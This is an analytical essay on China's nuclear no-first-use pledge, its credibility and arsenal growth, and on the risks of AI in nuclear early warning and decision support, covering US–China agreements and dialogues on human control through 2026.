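A few prominent Chinese figures have added to doubts about the pledge. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a major general and a dean at the PLA's National Defense University, reportedly said China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American missiles struck its territory, according to Lieggi's *Going Beyond the Stir*. Sha Zukang, China's former disarmament envoy to the UN, later called for a review of the pledge because of American pressure, according to Laura Zhou's *China should ‘fine-tune’ nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*. Neither man was announcing policy, and every Chinese leadership since 1964 has reaffirmed the pledge in its original wording.

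In a harder case, both sides could think they were keeping to the rules. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) assume that about a third of the missile's 300 launchers have a nuclear mission. American forces defending Taiwan would have good reason to bomb the launchers, and Chinese leaders might take the attack as an attempt to destroy their nuclear deterrent. Niu, drawing on the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, describes the resulting pressure as "use it or lose it".

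A congressional commission concluded in 2023 that China's policy probably leaves room for a nuclear response to such an attack. Mount also quotes Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2020, "I could drive a truck through that no first use policy."

Outsiders can check some of the behaviour that ought to go with a pledge. For decades China stored its warheads away from its missiles. Mount calls this a costly signal, because it made retaliation slower and left the force more exposed. Kristensen and Korda believe that the vast majority of warheads are still in storage, though perhaps 34 were with operational forces in January 2026. This is evidence of restraint in peacetime. In a crisis, however, China would want to move its warheads out to protect them, and the Americans would lose that evidence when they most needed it. Mount expects planners in both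 countries to prepare for first use by the other side whatever their governments have declared, and he is probably right.

### What allies would lose

Zhou argued in 2022 that America's allies "do not have to worry." He reasoned that an adversary would be unlikely to launch a nuclear strike on any of them because it would almost certainly bring devastating retaliation. In 2023 he applied this argument to North Korea, adding that fallout on so small a peninsula would make any victory meaningless.

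That deals with nuclear attack, since the pledge permits retaliation. Many allied governments also want the United States to deter conventional attack, and the pledge would weaken that deterrence. In *China and No First Use*, Alberque, a former director of NATO's arms control centre, argues that a state with stronger conventional forces might be tempted to attack once it no longer feared a nuclear response. Alberque fears that North Korea would grow more aggressive towards the South and that China would feel bolder about Taiwan.

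Such fears have led allies to oppose no first use. Mount reports that many, including some in Asia, objected strongly when the Biden administration consulted them on nuclear policy. The Obama administration had kept the option of first use in 2010, partly because it might be needed to deter a North Korean invasion, perhaps one backed by chemical and biological weapons. South Korea's conventional forces have since improved, so this reason is weaker now, though it still applies.

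Zhou's definition of no first use might help a little, because it allows nuclear retaliation for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. Washington could therefore still threaten a nuclear response to a chemical attack. China's 1964 promise has no such exception, so if both governments adopted Zhou's version, China would loosen its pledge and the United States would tighten its policy.

China could also do more to reassure America's allies. It promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but according to Mount it has not said publicly whether this covers countries under American nuclear protection. Liang, Flatoff and colleagues report in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* that Beijing again objected to such protection in a November 2025 policy paper and renewed its call for a five-power pledge. An explicit assurance to Japan and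 the Philippines would probably help Zhou's case more than another general appeal.

### The growing arsenal

In August 2024 Zhou cited SIPRI's estimate that China's arsenal had grown from 410 warheads in January 2023 to 500 in January 2024, and a Pentagon forecast of 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI's latest figures are about 600 for January 2025 and 620 for January 2026. The Bulletin's survey also gives 620, but the same researchers lead both projects, so it isn't independent confirmation.

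The Pentagon's December 2025 report put China's nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The report described slower production than in previous years, when the estimate was about 100 extra warheads a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its report a year earlier forecast growth until at least 2035 but did not repeat the earlier figure of 1,500 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*.

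Zhou treats the number of weapons and the policy on using them as separate matters. In 2022 he pointed out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be a fraction of the American stockpile. Beijing takes the same position. China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesman, answering questions about SIPRI's findings in June 2026, said China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and does not join arms races.

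Pan Zhenqiang, a retired PLA general, wrote in 2018 that to abandon no first use China "would need to greatly expand its nuclear arsenal". China expanded its arsenal soon afterwards. Mount acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that the pledge has changed, but thinks the build-up raises fair questions about what the pledge now means.

There are more innocent explanations for China's buildup. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have always sized the force according to their judgment of their main adversary, once the Soviet Union and now the United States. Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, also warns against assuming the worst. A bigger force can make a no-first-use pledge easier to keep, because more of it would survive an American first strike and China would have less reason to fire early.

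The types of weapon are more worrying than the total number. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon believes China is building warheads of less than 10 kilotons, suited to limited counterstrikes and to controlling escalation. A counterstrike is consistent with no first use. But Chinese strategists long held that nobody could control a nuclear war, and a force built for limited exchanges suggests that some of them now disagree.

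China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and American officials expect it to prepare them for launch on warning, which means firing on a sensor warning of incoming missiles, before any have landed. After a false alarm, China could then fire first while believing it was retaliating. Niu reports that Chinese experts consider this posture less likely now, since China has less need to fire in haste with a larger arsenal, but American officials draw the opposite conclusion from the silos. A pledge would not settle this disagreement, but China might settle it by explaining how it intends to operate the silos.

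### A ploy, or a subject for talks

In 2024 China formally asked the other four NPT nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty or issue a joint political statement. Alberque sees this as an attempt to distract attention from its nuclear build-up, deny any need for arms control and delay a response. He sees a pattern in the timing, since China made its 1964 pledge as it was breaking an earlier claim that it would not seek the bomb, and proposed a treaty in 1994 while refusing to join the others in halting nuclear tests. Niu says China made the 1994 proposal because Russia had just abandoned its own pledge.

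At Pugwash, Zhou replied by asking why everyone couldn't adopt the same ploy. This is a good answer to doubts about China's motives, since a treaty would bind China whatever Beijing's reasons for proposing it, but it does not address Alberque's point about conventional strength. In 2022 Zhou argued that the United States could make the pledge because of its "overwhelming conventional military superiority", then acknowledged in the next paragraph that the gap was closing in the western Pacific. As the gap closes, China gives up less by making the pledge and the United States gives up more. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, argued in 2018 that a limited nuclear strike on an invasion force in the Taiwan Strait could be preferable to losing the island.

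Mount accepts much of the criticism but still finds the idea useful. He does not expect the United States to declare a no-first-use policy in the foreseeable future, but a president could quietly order the Pentagon to develop better conventional options, so that nobody ever has to choose between using nuclear weapons and surrendering. He also wants the two governments to discuss no first use without trying to agree on a pledge. The Americans could ask what China would do if a conventional strike hit its nuclear forces or their command systems, and the Chinese could ask when Washington would consider using nuclear weapons in Korea. Mount thinks Beijing might prefer this to ordinary talks on risk reduction, because it could present its own policy as the model.

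This seems the most useful form of Zhou's proposal, since it addresses the cases that make the pledge doubtful. It still requires both governments to take part in talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but by the following spring China had declined a second meeting. Chinese officials wanted the political relationship stabilised first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

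The 2026 NPT review conference briefly gave the pledge more prominence. Its first draft, dated 6 May, called on all the nuclear powers to declare no first use and to adjust their doctrine and forces to match, according to Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states then worked together to remove more specific commitments from the text. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, largely because of a dispute over Iran. Washington had proposed multilateral talks on nuclear stability, and China's chief disarmament official, Sun Xiaobo, told delegates that China had "no interest in them".

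## Military AI and human control of nuclear decisions

A no-first-use pledge restrains leaders only if they know whether the other side has already attacked. Militaries are starting to use AI to interpret sensor data and advise commanders, so an AI error could mislead leaders about whether an attack has happened. Zhou has argued for the pledge at length but has mentioned AI only in passing.

### What Zhou has said about AI

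In a 2020 op-ed for The New York Times, Zhou wrote that as China's military caught up with America's, more rules would be needed in fields including space, cyberspace and AI. Gregory C. Allen, a former Pentagon official, quotes the sentence in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Zhou devoted two paragraphs of his February 2021 op-ed, fewer than a hundred words, to AI. He wrote that if nobody could keep AI out of weapons, China and the United States could lead in building international norms and reducing the risks. He wanted them to start while the technology was young, because militaries would be less willing to give up AI systems once they had paid for them and put them to use. He took this argument from John R. Allen, then president of Brookings, which runs the AI dialogue with CISS.

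Zhou wrote that it is hard to tell spying from warfare in a computer network, but that at a minimum neither China nor the United States should attack the other's critical networks, such as military command systems. Eventually, he suggested, the two might exchange lists of targets that neither would attack in any circumstances. He cited the 2013 arrangements in which Washington and Moscow linked their computer emergency teams, agreed to warn each other of cyber exercises and set up a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin.

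The target list is the most concrete of these ideas, but a promise to spare command networks would rule out some of the PLA's best targets. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described a Chinese strategy of attacking the links between American forces, such as satellite and internet connections, instead of destroying the forces ship by ship. AI is critical to that strategy because only computers can find such weak points fast enough in a battle. Each military would also learn from the list what the other most fears losing.

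Zhou told the South China Morning Post in April 2024 that China and the United States need to keep AI out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons, and that talks between the two militaries are important, according to the summary in CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*. This is his broadest proposal, but it takes up only one sentence of the summary, and "key military areas" could mean anything from launch orders to choosing targets.

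In a Stimson Center podcast recorded in December 2025 and released the following month, the host asked Zhou whether AI was the foundation of state power or the death knell of civilisation. Zhou said it would change everybody's life, then turned to the arms trade. He ranked China fourth among arms exporters but expected it and the United States to dominate sales because they dominate the use of AI. He said drones would do more and more of the fighting and might make up a third of aircraft in ten years, but he proposed no limits on them.

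If that forecast is right, it complicates his proposals for managing close encounters, because autonomous drones have no pilots. The 2014 memorandum relies on pilots to fly professionally, and the joint drills he wants would train them. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler similarly ask what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. The loss of a drone would probably cause less anger than the death of a crew, but commanders might take more risks with drones.

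Zhou returned to the subject of AI rules in mid-2026. In his June article on Hegseth, he suggested them as a topic for revived military talks. He also spoke at a Tsinghua lecture by Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Zhou said China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

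This repeats Zhou's 2021 idea, and he still had not said what the rules should forbid. It was also too late for the early start he wanted. Stokes and Remler write that American forces had already used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, so the reluctance John Allen predicted has probably set in.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

Biden and Xi came closer to a rule, though it took two attempts. At an earlier summit, the Americans hoped for an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control, but the two governments set up no formal talks on it, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. In May 2024, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva. The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*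 (2024), mentions AI risks and global governance in general terms.

At their last meeting, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* calls the agreement a surprise because China rarely discusses military affairs and had just snubbed the US defence secretary. Stokes and Remler credit the agreement to a year of "grinding diplomacy".

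The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could comply with it and still use AI to analyze satellite data, estimate whether missiles are approaching, rank possible responses and draft advice for the leader. American policy also requires a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI may still have a role in warning and decision support, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

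Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear powers also have no shared definition of keeping a "human in the loop" and no way to hold one another to it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, considers the principle necessary but insufficient. He writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into their nuclear command systems.

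### A false alarm with a person in charge

In 2022, Gregory Allen illustrated the danger with a scenario in which an AI-enabled Chinese warning system falsely reports an American surprise attack, and Beijing launches what it believes is a counterattack.

Suppose a satellite picks up an ambiguous flash during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI model combines it with other signs, such as American bombers in the air and a fault in a communications network, and estimates a high probability that an attack has begun. The model has never been trained or tested on a real nuclear attack, so nobody knows how reliable this estimate is. Another program turns the assessment into a short list of possible responses and shows how many minutes remain before the missiles land. Officers pass this to the leader, who chooses an option and gives the order without time to examine the data.

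China would have kept the 2024 agreement, because a person made the decision.

Kimball attributes this kind of failure to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Stress makes leaders more vulnerable to it, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Kimball also worries that a list of options written by an algorithm would leave out the more creative responses.

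People can overrule a machine, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. When a warning system reported five American missiles, he correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to involve so few. Petrov could see what was odd about the report, but he would have had less reason to doubt a system that had already analyzed the evidence and produced a plausible explanation.

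Human control helps only if the person in charge has some evidence that has not passed through the same model and enough time to examine it. A country that waits for an attack to land before retaliating has that time, and a false alarm does it little harm. If China prepares its new silo missiles for launch on warning, it will have far less time. Kimball recommends that all the nuclear powers move away from prompt retaliation, which would probably reduce the danger from false alarms more than another statement about human control would.

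The leader also needs advisers who can disagree with the machine. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that leave final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander. The newspaper's overall AI coverage grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim used keyword searches and takes the counts as evidence of the PLA's official commitments, whatever its officers privately believe.

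In January 2026, however, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission. Lim argues that the PLA is insisting on experienced commanders just as it runs out of them. In a false alarm, Xi might have few people around him with the standing to say that the computer was wrong.

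Zhou does not seem to have addressed this problem. Read literally, his 2024 remark goes further than the presidents did, since keeping AI out of nuclear weapons would also keep it out of nuclear warning. But he may have meant only the launch decision, and he has not explained what he thinks about cases where a person acts on bad advice from a machine. His colleagues at CISS have come closer to addressing it. In July 2026, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, hosted a CISS podcast, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, on whether AI in early warning and command systems will raise the risk of miscalculation as decision times shorten. Zhou was not one of the guests.

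### Whether two powers can lead

The 2024 agreement is the best evidence for Zhou's view that China and the United States can lead, because their presidents agreed on a narrow but important principle without waiting for other countries. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, has also called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI grows and for major powers to play a bigger role in security, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

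Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reports that the Pentagon twice asked to discuss AI risks with the PLA while he was there. Both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda. Allen quotes Zhou's 2020 op-ed as one of several Chinese calls for the kind of talks that the PLA was turning down. In his CSIS article, he suggests that the PLA refused because China was already winning praise for proposing dialogue and had little to gain from taking part.

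This is one American official's account of events before mid-2022. Xi has since agreed to the principle of human control over nuclear decisions. The earlier refusals fit Zhou's description of the Chinese system, in which officers wait for a decision from the top.

Neither country has led consistently in wider forums. The United States launched a set of principles for military AI in 2023, and Stokes and Remler count 54 other countries that support them. China backed a general call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but did not back the more detailed blueprint at the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

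China's 2016 and 2018 position papers for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. Gregory Allen complained that Chinese companies were meanwhile exporting weapons advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. A ban only on use also faces the difficulty Zhou described in 2021, that a military will be reluctant to do without a weapon it has already built.

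Xi wants the PLA to use more AI. In October 2022 he called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", Stokes told the commission. At a Politburo study session in July 2026 he urged wider use of AI and autonomous control in defence, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a Bloomberg report. Yuan (2026) describes AI as critical to the PLA's pursuit of "intelligentisation", with uses in reconnaissance, battlefield analysis and unmanned combat. Yuan also describes generative AI as a decision aid.

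Chinese military writers differ on how much decision-making to leave to commanders. In the journal China Military Science, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time. Another article in the same journal recommended algorithms that help commanders process information and form their own plans. Neither proposal necessarily extends to nuclear weapons. But Xi's policy makes it unlikely that Beijing would accept Zhou's 2024 proposal if "key military areas" included much more than nuclear weapons.

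A US–China agreement would also leave out Russia. The two countries could still start with their own systems, but they could not solve the nuclear problem alone.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, 2026). Washington at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

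The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel.

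On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

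Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though Trump said they had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned.

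So far this is a dialogue about advanced models, led by economic officials. An alert about a stolen or malfunctioning model could be valuable, but it would not help an officer decide whether a warning of incoming missiles is real. Gregory Allen warned in 2022 that the Chinese foreign ministry cannot speak with authority for the PLA, which belongs to the Communist Party and not to the government. Presumably the commerce ministry cannot either.

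Zhou's preference for military talks makes sense here. Stokes and Remler also want the two presidents to hand the subject to the revived military talks, where experts would work out what human control means in nuclear operations. The talks would extend to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler acknowledge the objection that Beijing has a poor record of keeping such commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. But they argue that American diplomats could still use the talks to explain how Washington would respond to particular actions.

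### Geiss's moratorium

At Tsinghua, Geiss said that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. According to Yang, Geiss still thought countries broadly agreed on some principles, including human control over the use of force and keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control. The second principle goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed, and if Kimball is right about what the three largest nuclear powers are building, their militaries aren't following it.

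Geiss then suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he would like the United States and China to take it up. He and Zhou therefore agree on who should act first. But Geiss proposed a particular kind of rule, which follows from Zhou's 2021 argument because a moratorium would stop militaries before they had paid for a capability and come to depend on it.

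The thresholds would be hard to set because scientists would have to find limits that matter in war and that outsiders can check, and most of what makes a military system autonomous is software. A limit on capability might also fail to prevent a false alarm. A model below the limit can still give bad advice, and the danger depends on how much officers trust it.

Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These would not stop a leader from escalating on an AI's advice. A narrower rule would be more useful for that purpose, requiring people to check a nuclear warning against data the AI has not processed before any leader receives it as confirmed. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and each side could use these reports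 to describe such a rule to the other. Neither could easily verify that the other was following it, but both would have good reason to do so, since a government that acts on its own false alarm can expect missile retaliation.
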